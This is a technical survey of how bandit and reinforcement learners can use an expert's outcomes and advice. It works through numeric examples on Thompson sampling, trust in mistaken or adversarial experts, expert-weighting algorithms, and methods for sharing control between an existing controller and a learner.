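The expert cures 90% of patients in world 1 and 20% in world 2, so a learner that doesn't know which world is real expects the expert to cure 55%. The entropy of the outcome is then h(0.55) = 0.9928 bits. If the learner knew the world, the entropy would be h(0.9) = 0.4690 or h(0.2) = 0.7219, an average of 0.5955. The difference, 0.397 bits, is the information the outcome carries about the world, and also about the best treatment, because each world has a different one.

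The information the learner gains from its own trial depends on which treatment it tries. Treatment A cures 90% of patients in one world and 10% in the other, which averages 50% at even odds, so trying it yields h(0.5) − h(0.9) = 1 − 0.4690 = 0.531 bits. Treatment B cures 20% in both worlds, so trying it yields no information. Thompson sampling at even odds picks each treatment half the time, so the average trial is worth 0.266 bits, and the rule selects the expert.

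The table gives the same calculation for two other pairs of worlds. The success rates are those of A and B, in that order.

| World 1 | World 2 | Expert's outcome (bits) | Trial of A (bits) | Trial of B (bits) | Learner's average trial (bits) | Source chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Own trial |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.091 | 0.214 | 0.029 | 0.122 | Own trial |
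| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.397 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.266 | Expert |

In the second pair, the expert's outcome does carry information, because the expert cures 90% of patients in one world and 60% in the other. But A cures 90% in one world and 40% in the other, and this difference is large enough to make the learner's average trial more useful than the expert's outcome, even though a trial of B reveals very little.

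When there are more than a few worlds, the learner has to estimate these quantities. It uses its current beliefs to simulate outcomes for the expert and for each of its own actions, then calculates how far each outcome would shift its beliefs about the best action. Its estimate for the expert, or for an action, is the average shift over the simulated outcomes.

The rule uses the average trial, although the learner knows which action it took by the time it processes the result. It could therefore use its own result after trying A and the expert's after trying B. This would yield 0.464 bits per round instead of 0.397 in the third pair, and 0.153 instead of 0.122 in the second.

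A learner could also choose its actions partly for the information they provide. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) proposes a method that minimises the squared expected regret per bit of information about the best action. In the third pair, giving A has an expected regret of 0.05 and giving B has one of 0.35, and only A is informative, so this method always starts with A. The learner's own trial is then worth 0.531 bits, more than the expert's outcome. The expert's outcome is worth more in the table only because Thompson sampling gives B in half of its first trials.

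### When the expert's outcomes are worthless

The expert's outcome is worth nothing in the first pair because the best treatment cures 80% in both worlds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that an expert outcome carries no information about the best action exactly when the learner would predict the same outcomes whichever action turned out to be best. If the best action has the same outcome distribution in every world on the list, no number of expert outcomes changes the learner's beliefs.

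Without that stronger condition, a worthless source can become valuable later. Suppose that in one patient population the better of two drugs relieves pain by 10 points and the other by 5, while in a second population the figures are 5 and 0. The learner doesn't know which population it is treating or which drug is better, and all four combinations are equally likely. The expert always gives the better drug, so an outcome of 10 or 5 identifies the population but carries no information about which drug is better. The learner then tries drug A and sees 5 points of relief. Either A is the better drug and this is the second population, or B is the better drug and this is the first. The expert's next outcome will show which, so its value has risen from 0 bits to 1.

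*Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) finds the same obstacle in an economic model of people who act one after another. Each person has a private clue about the state of the world and sees what happened to earlier people but not what they did. When an action is more likely to succeed if it suits the state, as in the first pair of worlds, accurate private clues can stop the group from ever learning which action is right. If the clues are noisy enough, the group learns from almost any starting point, because people with poor clues mostly follow the public evidence, and later people can therefore infer their actions and interpret the results.

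An ignorant colleague can therefore teach the learner more than an expert can. In the first pair of worlds, a clinician who gives everyone treatment A cures 80% of patients in one world and 40% in the other. If the learner knows that the clinician always does this, each outcome is worth 0.125 bits, as much as one of the learner's own trials, while the expert's outcomes are still worth nothing.

A single prescription from a perfect expert, by contrast, gives the learner the full bit in all three pairs of worlds. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) studied Thompson sampling with records of both the expert's actions and the rewards. One version of the learner treated the actions as random picks and learned only from their rewards, which reduced regret marginally. Another version also considered how likely an expert of a given competence would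 be to choose those actions, which reduced regret substantially. If a clinic can choose what to release, it is usually better to ask for its prescriptions than for its outcomes.

### What the simulations found

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested both uses of expert outcomes on simulated bandits with 500 candidate worlds and 50 actions. Outcomes were whole numbers from −50 to 50 and were used directly as rewards. The learner started with equal probability on every world. They ran each experiment with 50 random seeds.

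In the symmetric version, every world had the same 50 outcome distributions but assigned them to different actions. Expert data provided before the start did not help, as the theory predicts. A learner that updated only on the expert's outcomes never learned, and its regret grew linearly. The learner that used only its own trials did best. The source-choice rule also consistently chose the learner's own trials, without being instructed to ignore the expert's outcomes.

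In the asymmetric version, the distributions differed slightly from action to action and from world to world. A learner that had seen 2,000 expert outcomes beforehand had almost no regret from its first round. When the learner instead had to choose a source in each round, its regret under the rule after 2,000 rounds was 12% and 8% lower than that of the two learners that always used one source. The researchers consider this significant because the improvement needs no extra samples, although it does need extra computation in every round.

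The third version, called strongly asymmetric, produced much larger gains. After picking the true world at random, the researchers changed one of its actions so that it always gave a reward of exactly 2, which made it the best action. The source-choice rule then had 99% lower regret after 500 steps than ordinary Thompson sampling. When the learner received five expert outcomes in advance, it had no regret at any point in any run.

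A rough calculation shows why so few outcomes are enough. In the other 499 worlds, a 2 comes up about once in 101 outcomes. One expert outcome of 2 therefore raises the true world's probability from 0.2% to about 17%. A second raises it to about 95%, and a third to above 99.9%.

This last experiment shows how large the gain can be when an outcome identifies the true world. It does not show the average gain the learner should have expected, because the researchers put the distinctive action in the true world only, whereas the theorem averages over all the worlds the learner considers possible. The 12% and 8% figures are better guides to problems where the candidate worlds resemble one another.

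### A lower bound on paper and lower regret in practice

The theorem lowers an upper bound on regret, but the actual regret can be far below that bound. In the third pair of worlds, a learner that learned nothing and gave every patient A would lose 5 recoveries per 100 patients on average, which is less than the 8.3 that the bound allows a Thompson sampling learner. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) points to a more extreme case. Thompson sampling has good guarantees for some problems with infinitely many actions, even though entropy can be infinite in such problems, which makes the older bound useless.

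Regret can even be higher when the limit is lower, as a variation on an example from *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* shows. Suppose there are 101 treatments, numbered 0 to 100, and their outcomes aren't random. With probability one-half, treatment 0 is best and scores 1, while all the others score 0. Otherwise, one of the other 100 is best and scores 0.8, the remaining 99 score 0, and treatment 0 earns a small score that is different for each possible best treatment. Trying treatment 0 once therefore reveals which treatment is best.

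Without an expert, Thompson sampling tries treatment 0 at least half the time until it knows which treatment is best, and its expected regret is less than 1.3 points. Suppose the learner first sees one expert outcome. If the score is 1, treatment 0 is best and the learner has no regret. A score of 0.8 rules out treatment 0. Thompson sampling never tries an action that has no chance of being best, so it then works through the other 100 treatments one at a time, making 49.5 wrong choices on average and losing 0.8 points on each. Over both cases, expected regret is 19.8 points, more than fifteen times what it was without the expert, even though the expert's outcome supplied exactly one bit about the best treatment and lowered the bound by 12%. Thompson sampling caused this increase, since a learner that chose treatment 0 for its information would have avoided it.

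The bound can also understate the benefit of expert data. Suppose the data narrow 50 equally plausible actions down to five. The entropy falls from 5.6 bits to 2.3, which lowers the bound by 36% if C stays the same. But C depends on the number of actions, and Thompson sampling never tries the 45 that the data have excluded. With C recalculated for five actions, the bound falls by 80%. Hao and colleagues point out, for expert demonstrations, that entropy grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so an analysis based on entropy alone leaves out most of the benefit of excluding actions.

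For the hardest problems, regret tracks uncertainty about the best action more closely. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) proves lower limits on regret for learners that gather at least a minimum of information, and these match the upper limits except for a factor of √(log K), where K is the number of actions. With 50 actions, expert data would have to reduce the uncertainty from log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits to less than 1 bit before the two limits together guaranteed lower regret, even if all other constants were equal.

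*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) works out how regret depends on the learner's prior when there are two actions and two possible worlds. If the learner initially assigns probability p to the true world, its worst-case regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √(T/p) when p is small and to √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore cuts worst-case regret by a factor of about three.

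An unlucky outcome can mislead the learner. If world 1 of the third pair is real, the expert's first patient has a 10% chance of not recovering. By the same formulas, the learner's belief in the true world would then drop from 0.5 to 0.11, and its worst-case regret would roughly double. The theorem averages over such cases, so a hospital that consults only one small set of records could do worse than that average.

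### What the learner must know beforehand

The update assumes that the real world is one of those the learner considers. Suppose the learner considers only the two worlds of the third pair, where the best treatment cures 90% or 20%, but A in fact cures 40% and B 60%. The expert gives B and cures 60%. This fits neither world well, but it fits the 90% world, where A is better, slightly more closely, so each outcome adds about 0.1 bits of evidence on average for A. After 2,000 expert outcomes, the learner is almost certain of the wrong answer. Results from its own patients would eventually correct the error, since A cures far fewer than the 90% it expects. But the learner would have to give A to about 320 patients to return to even odds, and about 64 fewer of them would recover than with B.

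A longer list of worlds reduces this danger but makes the calculations harder. Jarne Ornia and colleagues limited the number of worlds and actions in their simulations so that they could compute every update exactly. They leave to future work continuous sets of worlds, neural-network approximations and problems in which actions change the situation. Robots and language-model agents generally involve all three.

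When the learner has no list, an expert's outcomes can help in a different way. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) considers a learner that knows the average reward of the best action and a minimum gap between it and the next best. Such a learner can keep its total regret below a fixed limit however long it runs, which is impossible if it knows only the gap. An expert's outcomes reveal that average. In the first pair of worlds, the outcomes had no value because the learner already knew that the best treatment cures 80%. A learner that didn't know this could get the figure from the expert's outcomes, try a treatment that cures only 40%, and conclude that a better one exists.

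### Using both sources, and an expert who changes

The source-choice rule matters only when the learner cannot process both observations. A computer reading two columns of a hospital database, for example, can use both. In the third pair of worlds, the expert's outcome and the learner's own trial are together worth 0.541 bits, compared with 0.397 for the expert's outcome alone. The combined value is less than the sum of the separate values, 0.663, because the two sources provide some of the same information. In the pain example, the combined value is greater than the sum. A trial alone is worth half a bit on average and the expert's outcome alone is worth nothing, but together they always identify the better drug.

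The rule can mislead when observations take effort to collect and the learner must commit in advance, because it looks only one step ahead and scores each source separately. It assigns no value to an observation that is useful only in combination with a later one. If a nurse has time for one follow-up call a day, to either a patient of the expert or a patient of the learner, the rule is a reasonable way to choose, but planning several days of calls together could work better.

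Finally, the theory assumes that the expert does not change and that its outcomes come from the best action. The update therefore fails if the expert errs, deceives or is still learning. Suppose world 1 of the third pair is real, but the expert starts out giving B and cures 20% of patients. The learner expects exactly this in world 2, so ten such outcomes add about 20 bits of evidence for the wrong world. Once the expert switches to A, it takes about 12 further outcomes to cancel that evidence. Jarne Ornia and colleagues regard experts who learn alongside the learner as the most critical extension of their work.

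## Estimating how far an expert can be trusted

The update for a trusted expert treats every expert outcome as the result of the best action. Few experts always choose the best action, so a learner needs to estimate the expert's reliability, meaning how often, and in which situations, the expert acts well. An average can hide situations in which the expert does badly. For example, if one case in ten is rare, a clinician who picks the better of two drugs in 95% of common cases and 50% of rare ones is right about 90% of the time overall, but does no better than chance on the rare cases.

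The pattern of an expert's errors matters as much as their number. An occasionally mistaken expert errs in no consistent direction. A biased expert errs the same way each time, such as by always preferring a familiar drug, so more data make a trusting learner more confident in the wrong conclusion. A deceptive expert errs deliberately to mislead the learner and may act well for a while to gain trust.

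A consistent error can still be useful to a learner that recognises it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a system on experts' judgments about which of two robot motions is better. Their method fits a reward R to the motions and a trust value α to each expert:

P(expert prefers motion x to motion y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (R(x) − R(y))))

If x is better by two units, an expert with α = 1 prefers it 88% of the time, one with α = 0 half the time, and one with α = −1 only 12% of the time. Only the expert with α = 0 teaches the system nothing, because the system learns from the one with α = −1 by reversing that expert's judgments.

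### A wrong belief that experience does not correct

Misplaced trust can do permanent damage. Take the earlier pair of worlds, in which treatments A and B cure 90% and 20% of patients in world 1, and 10% and 20% in world 2. World 1 is real, but the expert picks treatments at random and so cures 55%. A learner that assumes a perfect expert expects a cure rate of 90% in world 1 and 20% in world 2. Each recovery therefore adds log₂(0.9/0.2) = 2.17 bits of evidence for world 1, and each failure adds log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits for world 2. If the expert cures a share s of patients, the average evidence for world 1 per outcome is

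2.17s − 3(1 − s)

At s = 0.55 this is −0.16 bits, so the learner drifts slowly and noisily towards world 2. The evidence still favours the true world about a quarter of the time after 100 outcomes, but only about 3% of the time after 1,000.

A learner that wrongly favors world 2 gives B, which cures 20% of patients in both worlds. The results therefore match what it predicts and don't reveal the error, even though 70 fewer patients per 100 recover than would with A. Thompson sampling keeps a small chance of trying A, which would expose the error. But after 100 expert outcomes with average evidence, that chance is about one in 50,000 per patient, and it shrinks with every further batch of outcomes.

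The average evidence is zero when s = 3/5.17, or 0.58. An expert who picks the better treatment with probability c cures 0.9c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.7c of patients in world 1, so the threshold is

c = (0.58 − 0.2) / 0.7 ≈ 0.54

If the expert is right more than 54% of the time, the learner eventually settles on the true world, though more slowly than with a perfect expert. An expert who is right 80% of the time supplies 0.93 bits per outcome, compared with 1.65 from a perfect expert.

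Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the general rule that, with enough data, a trusting learner settles on the world in which a perfect expert's outcomes would be closest to those the learner sees. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per outcome that separates the real distribution from the assumed one. The threshold depends on the worlds the learner considers. If A and B cure 90% and 40% in world 1 and 40% and 60% in world 2, the expert has to be right 75% of the time. An error is easier to correct with this pair of worlds, though, because a learner that wrongly gives B expects to cure 60% and cures only 40%. After 100 outcomes from a random expert, about 270 of the learner's own trials of B would bring it back to even odds between the two worlds.

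Treatment B in the original pair is what *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions* (2023) calls an uninformative action. Its results cannot separate the remaining hypotheses, so choosing it can stall learning. Economists have studied the same problem. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) describes how people with a wrong model of the world can settle on actions whose results never contradict it. Learning can also stall when the model is correct. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) consider a decision maker who is learning how strongly an outcome responds to an action. If each action is a smooth function of current beliefs, the actions generally vary too little to reveal the answer. Deliberate or random experiments can solve this problem, but an overconfident learner runs very few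 of them.

### Mistaken and adversarial experts in simulation

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested trusting learners on their asymmetric bandits. One expert produced an outcome of the best action some of the time and of another, randomly chosen action the rest of the time. At worst, this expert's data did not reduce regret at all. As the share of outcomes from the best action rose, the learner found the right answer, but much more slowly than with a perfect expert.

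An adversarial expert mixed genuine outcomes with outcomes typical of the best action in a different world, one chosen to make a learner who believed in it do as badly as possible. The learner still reached zero regret if genuine outcomes were common enough, but when they were rare, its regret rose above that of a learner with no expert data.

Random mistakes spread over dozens of actions don't favour any particular false world, while the adversary's outcomes all support the same one. This difference disappears with only two treatments, because every mistake in world 1 is a use of B, and B's results look exactly like a perfect expert's results in world 2. The 54% threshold therefore applies equally to a clinician who uses B carelessly and to one who uses it deliberately.

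### Holding beliefs about the expert as well as the world

The remedy that Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose is to treat the expert's policy as a second unknown. The learner assigns a probability to every combination of a world and a policy, and after each expert outcome it updates them together:

P(world, policy | outcome) ∝ P(world, policy) × Σ policy(a) × P(outcome | a, world), summed over all actions a

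For example, suppose that the learner thinks the expert is equally likely to be perfect or to pick at random, and that 11 of the expert's first 20 patients recover.

| World | Expert | Expected cure rate | Probability after 11 recoveries in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect | 90% | 0.03% |
| 1 | Random | 55% | 99.7% |
| 2 | Perfect | 20% | 0.3% |
| 2 | Random | 15% | 0.02% |

A learner that assumes the expert is perfect would conclude from the same 20 patients that world 2 is 90% likely. The learner that allows for an expert who chooses at random is almost certain of world 1, and it has also learned that the expert's choices are not worth copying.

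With many worlds and actions, there are too many combinations to list, so the algorithm samples world–policy pairs and gives each one a weight. After observing an expert's outcome, it multiplies each pair's weight by the probability that the pair assigned to that outcome, then rescales the weights and, if necessary, redraws the sample. The learner's own trials change only its beliefs about the world. The rule for choosing a source stays the same, but the estimated value of the expert's outcome now accounts for uncertainty about the expert's policy.

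Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested this with 500 worlds, 20 actions and an expert who played the best action half the time and otherwise picked one at random. In symmetric bandits, where the expert's outcomes are of no use to a learner, the trusting learner and the modelling learner both ignored the expert and did about as well as a learner using only its own data. In strongly asymmetric bandits, the trusting learner had high and lasting regret, while the modelling learner came to rely on its own trials.

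The second test was especially hard for a learner that assumes a perfect expert. The best action in the true world always yielded exactly 2, so this learner gives any other outcome probability zero in that world. After it sees one such outcome, Bayes' rule permanently excludes the true world. Even an expert who was right 99% of the time would eventually cause this failure.

The modelling learner avoided the harm but apparently also lost some of the benefit. An expert who earns exactly 2 about half the time gives a strong clue about which world the learner is in, because a 2 is so rare in the other worlds. One likely reason the learner didn't benefit more from this clue is that the method starts by assuming the expert's policy is independent of the world. If its starting beliefs favour no particular action, the learner initially expects the expert to pick the best of 20 actions only 5% of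 the time, though an expert should pick it much more often.

*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) keeps the assumption that more competent advisers make better choices. Its agent receives suggested actions and models the adviser with the exponential formula that ExPerior uses for experts, where λ measures competence. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 1 suggests the best one 67% of the time. The agent starts with five possible values of λ, from 0 (random suggestions) to 10, and updates its beliefs about λ and the hidden state together.

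In Tag, a game in which the agent chases a target it often cannot see, modelling the adviser's reliability, λ, helped most when the advice was poor. An agent without advice scored −10.7. With a poor adviser (λ = 1), agents that did not model reliability scored between −13.7 and −12.7, while the agent that inferred λ scored −8.0. With a good adviser (λ = 5), an agent that followed every suggestion did nearly as well as the one that inferred λ, scoring −3.3 against −2.8.

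Reliability can also change, for instance when an operator tires. Asmar and Kochenderfer allow for this by letting the adviser's type switch with a small probability at each step, so older evidence gradually counts for less. When the adviser did not change, a 5% switching probability lowered scores by at most 0.3 points in any of the nine comparisons. However, none of the five types is worse than random, so this agent could learn to ignore a consistently wrong adviser but not to reverse the advice.

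### What an expert's outcomes cannot reveal

More elaborate beliefs do not remove every ambiguity. An expert who always picks B in world 1 cures 20% of patients, and so does a perfect expert in world 2. Seeing more outcomes never changes the learner's relative odds for these two explanations. Seeing the prescriptions would not help either, because both experts always prescribe B.

The learner can tell the two worlds apart by trying A, which cures 90% of patients in world 1 and 10% in world 2. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that it is in world 2 with a perfect expert. Each recovery with A multiplies the odds of world 1 by nine, so three in a row raise them from 1:99 to about 7:1. Trying A three times means 0.3 fewer recoveries on average if the expert was right, while never trying it means 0.7 fewer recoveries per patient if the expert was wrong.

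This test works because the learner can see whether patients recover. A learner that must also infer from the expert what counts as success cannot use it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any goal if the observer assumes nothing about how the person plans. For example, someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal and always picks the worst action for it. Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the second explanation, because it is about as simple as the first. The observer must also assume something about what people want or how they err.

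Hosseini and colleagues face the same ambiguity, since reversing the reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted judgments unchanged. They resolve it by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones, though with a single expert there is no majority to rely on. In synthetic tests where the assumption held, their method chose the right direction about 99% of the time.

Outside knowledge about the size of the error can serve the same purpose. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, study a learner that wants to find the best treatment with few new trials and has old records of each treatment's results, possibly from a different kind of patient. They prove that if the learner knows nothing about the size of the bias, any method that saves trials when the records are accurate will need more trials than a method that ignores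 the records for some misleading records. If the designer can supply an upper limit on the bias, their algorithm calculates two ranges for each treatment's average result, one from the new trials alone and one from all the data with an allowance for bias, and uses the tighter limits. It needs fewer trials than the standard method when the records are good and about as many when they are not.

A similar limit resolves the two-treatment example. If a hospital knows that its clinician picks the better treatment at least 60% of the time, the clinician cures at least 62% of patients in world 1 and at most 20% in world 2, so the learner can tell the worlds apart.

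### Weighing advisers by their track record

An older approach does without any model of the world or of the advisers. Hedge gives each adviser a weight, follows one adviser at random in proportion to the weights, and then reduces the weight of every adviser who did badly:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

The loss lies between 0 and 1, and the learning rate η sets how heavily it is penalized. Suppose three advisers predict whether each patient will recover, and η is 0.69, so that each error halves the weight of the adviser who made it.

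| Round | Advisers who err | Learner's chance of error | Weights afterwards (advisers 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 67% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 57%, 29%, 14% |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 71% | 44%, 44%, 11% |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 56% | 62%, 31%, 8% |

The learner makes 2.2 errors on average, against one for the best adviser. Over T rounds with N advisers and a suitable η, the guarantee is

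E[learner's total loss] − best adviser's total loss ≤ √(T × ln N / 2)

With three advisers and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 23 extra errors, and with 100 advisers it is 48. As *Robust Online Learning* (2026) stresses, the guarantee holds for any set of advisers, so the designer can also add artificial ones. Adviser 3 is always wrong, and Hedge would only learn to ignore it. Adding an artificial adviser that predicts the opposite of each existing one lets Hedge exploit consistent errors, and raises the three-adviser bound by only 28%.

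Hedge needs to know how every adviser would have done, which a learner in a bandit problem does not find out. EXP4 handles this case, and *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023) sets out its steps. The learner picks an adviser according to the weights and takes an action that the adviser recommends. It then charges every adviser an estimated loss:

estimated loss = observed loss × (adviser's probability for the action taken) / (learner's overall probability for that action)

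Suppose three advisers have equal weight, two recommend A and one recommends B. The learner chooses A with probability two-thirds. If A fails, the two advisers who recommended it each get an estimated loss of 1/(2/3) = 1.5, and the third gets zero. With η = 0.5, the weights become 24%, 24% and 51%. Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the learner did not try an action, so each adviser's estimated loss equals its true loss on average.

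With less feedback, the regret bound is larger, of order √(K × T × ln N) for K actions, T rounds and N advisers. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the factor ln N comes from weighing the advisers and K from the variability of the estimated losses. Treating each adviser as a separate slot machine would replace K with N, which makes the bound larger when there are many advisers and few actions.

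EXP4 can avoid the trusting learner's mistake. If one adviser always recommends B and another always recommends A, EXP4 tries both and learns that A cures 90% of patients. But it needs the advisers' recommendations before it acts, as well as outcomes, and its regret compares it only with those advisers. If they all recommend B, EXP4 has no regret even though 70 fewer patients in every 100 recover than would with A.

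An expert can also build a good record in order to deceive the learner. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) pairs an honest adviser who is right with probability μ with a malicious one who knows every outcome in advance. The learner averages their predictions using Hedge-type weights with a fixed penalty. If the malicious adviser has to plan every lie before the start, the learner's long-run loss is 1 − μ per round, no worse than the honest adviser's. But an adviser who can react to events can lie when its weight is high and tell the truth when its weight has dropped. With μ = 0.9 and a penalty that halves the weight, this simple strategy raises the loss from 10% to at least 11.5%, and no strategy can raise it above 19%. The increase depends on how far one lie moves the weights, so smaller penalties reduce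 it. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that an adaptive version of the algorithm performs as well as possible in the long run.

### Why a learner that is still improving scores too low

An algorithm that treats the learner and the expert as two advisers, and chooses between them by their past records, can undervalue the learner, because its early record understates how well it will later perform. Suppose a clinician cures 70% of patients, and the learner starts at 50% but would reach 80% after treating 200 patients. The learner's early failures make it less likely to be chosen, so it treats fewer patients and improves more slowly. If it is chosen for only 5% of patients, 4,000 patients must arrive before it has treated 200.

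Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) call this starvation in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* and prove that no method of combining learners can prevent it in the worst case. In their counterexample, one of two learners would have constant total regret if run alone, but every method of choosing between the two has regret that grows linearly. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how the learners cope with sparse feedback. They assume that a learner's regret grows at most in proportion to the size of the scaled-up losses it receives when the combining algorithm rarely picks it. Many standard bandit algorithms, including Thompson sampling, meet this condition as they are or after small changes.

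The CORRAL algorithm reduces a learner's probability of acting more gently than exponential weights does. Under exponential weights with η = 0.5, a learner whose estimated losses exceed the other learner's by 20 has about one chance in 22,000 of acting. Under CORRAL's basic rule it has one in 11, because the inverse of its probability grows linearly with its losses instead of exponentially. CORRAL also raises the learning rate of a learner whose probability has become very small, so that it can recover quickly once it improves. With M learners, the regret is at most of order √(M × T) + M × R(T), up to logarithmic factors, where R(T) is the regret of the chosen learner on its own. The designer has to know R(T) in advance to set the initial learning rate that gives this guarantee.

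Singla, Hassani and Krause (2017), in *Learning to Use Learners' Advice*, reach a similar impossibility result for advisers that learn only when the algorithm picks them, even when they use well-known methods such as Hedge. Their remedy is to have the algorithm control what the advisers learn from. In some rounds it follows an adviser but blocks the adviser's feedback, which takes a single bit of communication. If an adviser's own regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, the combined regret then grows as T^(2/3), which is faster but still slower than linear.

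More recent methods try to judge learners by their progress as well as their past losses. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (2023) uses the rewards to estimate how fast each learner's regret is growing, then balances regret across the learners using those estimates, so R(T) need not be known beforehand. In the experiments of *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026), sharing data among the learners improved the performance of the algorithm that chose between them. Sharing addresses the cause of starvation, because a learner assigned 5% of the patients can also learn from the other 95%. To do so, it needs the expert's prescriptions as well as the results.

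## Dividing control between an existing policy and a learner

Factories, aircraft and walking robots usually come with a controller that already works. Many use PID controllers, which set a valve or a rudder according to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Such a controller can act at any moment, but engineers tune it on a simplified model of the system, so a learner may be able to do better. The designer has to decide which of the two acts at each step while the learner improves. This decision, unlike a choice between advisers in a bandit problem, also affects which situations come next and what data the learner's critic trains on.

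Copying the controller into the learner's policy and continuing with reinforcement learning can make the policy worse. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) combined a medium-quality policy with an untrained critic. Performance fell because the critic's arbitrary values pulled the policy away from what it already did well. The methods below avoid this by keeping the existing policy separate and unchanged.

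### Taking the action with the higher value

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method known as IBRL. It first clones a policy from demonstrations, and this clone serves as the expert. In each state s, the expert proposes an action a_E and the learner proposes a_L. The system takes whichever the critic gives the higher value Q(s, a). The same comparison enters the critic's training, where the target for the previous action becomes

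r + γ × max( Q(s′, a_E′), Q(s′, a_L′) )

Suppose the reward r is zero, γ is 0.99, and in the next state s′ the critic gives the expert's action 0.8 and the learner's 0.1. Using the expert's action makes the target 0.79 instead of 0.10. The critic therefore learns early that going through s′ leads to success, even though the learner cannot yet finish the task alone. In simulation, removing the expert from the training target hurt performance more than removing it from the choice of actions.

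On real robot arms, the hardest test was hanging a cloth on a hook after 30 demonstrations and 30,000 steps of practice. IBRL succeeded in 85% of trials and the cloned policy in 65%. Two other reinforcement learning methods that used the same demonstrations succeeded in 15% and 35%. When a block lay at the edge of the camera's view, a position absent from the demonstrations, IBRL picked it up 95% of the time and the cloned policy never did. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies both rules to several agents that learn from one human demonstrator.

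Hu and colleagues also point out that if the critic initially rates the best action below the expert's, the system may never try that action and so never correct the rating. Their "soft" variant chooses between the two proposals at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × Q), where β controls how strongly the choice favours the higher value. This variant worked better when the learner received exact positions, but it was unnecessary with camera images, possibly because an update for one image also changes the values of similar ones.

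### Letting the expert go first

In jump-start reinforcement learning (JSRL), the expert plays the first h steps of every episode and the learner plays the rest. At first, h covers the whole task, and it shrinks each time their combined performance passes a threshold. If a task takes 100 steps and the expert plays the first 90, the learner only has to learn the last ten.

A combination lock shows why this helps. Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices between two buttons, and the learner receives no reward until it opens. Random pressing succeeds about once in a million attempts. If an expert makes the first 19 choices correctly, half of the learner's attempts succeed. Once the learner knows the last choice, it can start learning the one before. Uchendu and colleagues prove that the experience needed then grows polynomially with the length of the task instead of exponentially. The proof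 assumes that the expert visits the states the best policy would visit, though its actions there may be poor.

In simulation, a robot arm had to lift a particular object after 20 demonstrations. JSRL succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 29% for the same learner with only the demonstrations in its memory and 5% for the cloned expert. Drawing h at random for each episode led to similar final results but slower early progress, so the states the expert reaches seem to matter more than gradually reducing its control. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines the two approaches by drawing h at random and lowering its maximum only while performance is above a threshold. A bad expert, such as one that stands still in a maze, can still hold the learner back until the schedule ends.

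*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) also tests a version in which the expert controls the first part of training instead of the first part of each episode. The expert acts alone for a fixed number of steps, then the learner takes over permanently, with the expert's experience in its memory.

### Adding a correction to the expert's action

Residual learning keeps the expert in charge of every step and adds a learned correction:

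action = expert's action + correction

According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), learned corrections to a fixed controller date back to 1988. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train such a correction in less than three hours on a real robot arm that inserts a block between two standing blocks. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-designed controller succeeded in 20 of 20 trials both with and without the correction. When they were misaligned, it succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and 15 of 20 with the correction.

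*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) adds two precautions. The correction starts at zero, so the system initially performs exactly as well as its controller. The critic then trains alone until its error is small, because an untrained critic would lead the learner to make harmful corrections.

Designers often cap the correction as well. In the experiments in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), learning usually collapsed if the correction pushed the robot too far from the demonstrated situations. But staying close to the original policy can limit performance, according to the same paper. Suppose the expert chooses −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the cap is 0.3. The system can then reach only actions between −0.5 and 0.1, even if it learns that 0.8 would be best.

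The correction needs only the expert's output, so it also works on top of large pretrained robot models. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) used it to train a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands entirely in the real world. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) adds a gate that applies the correction only when the critic predicts enough benefit.

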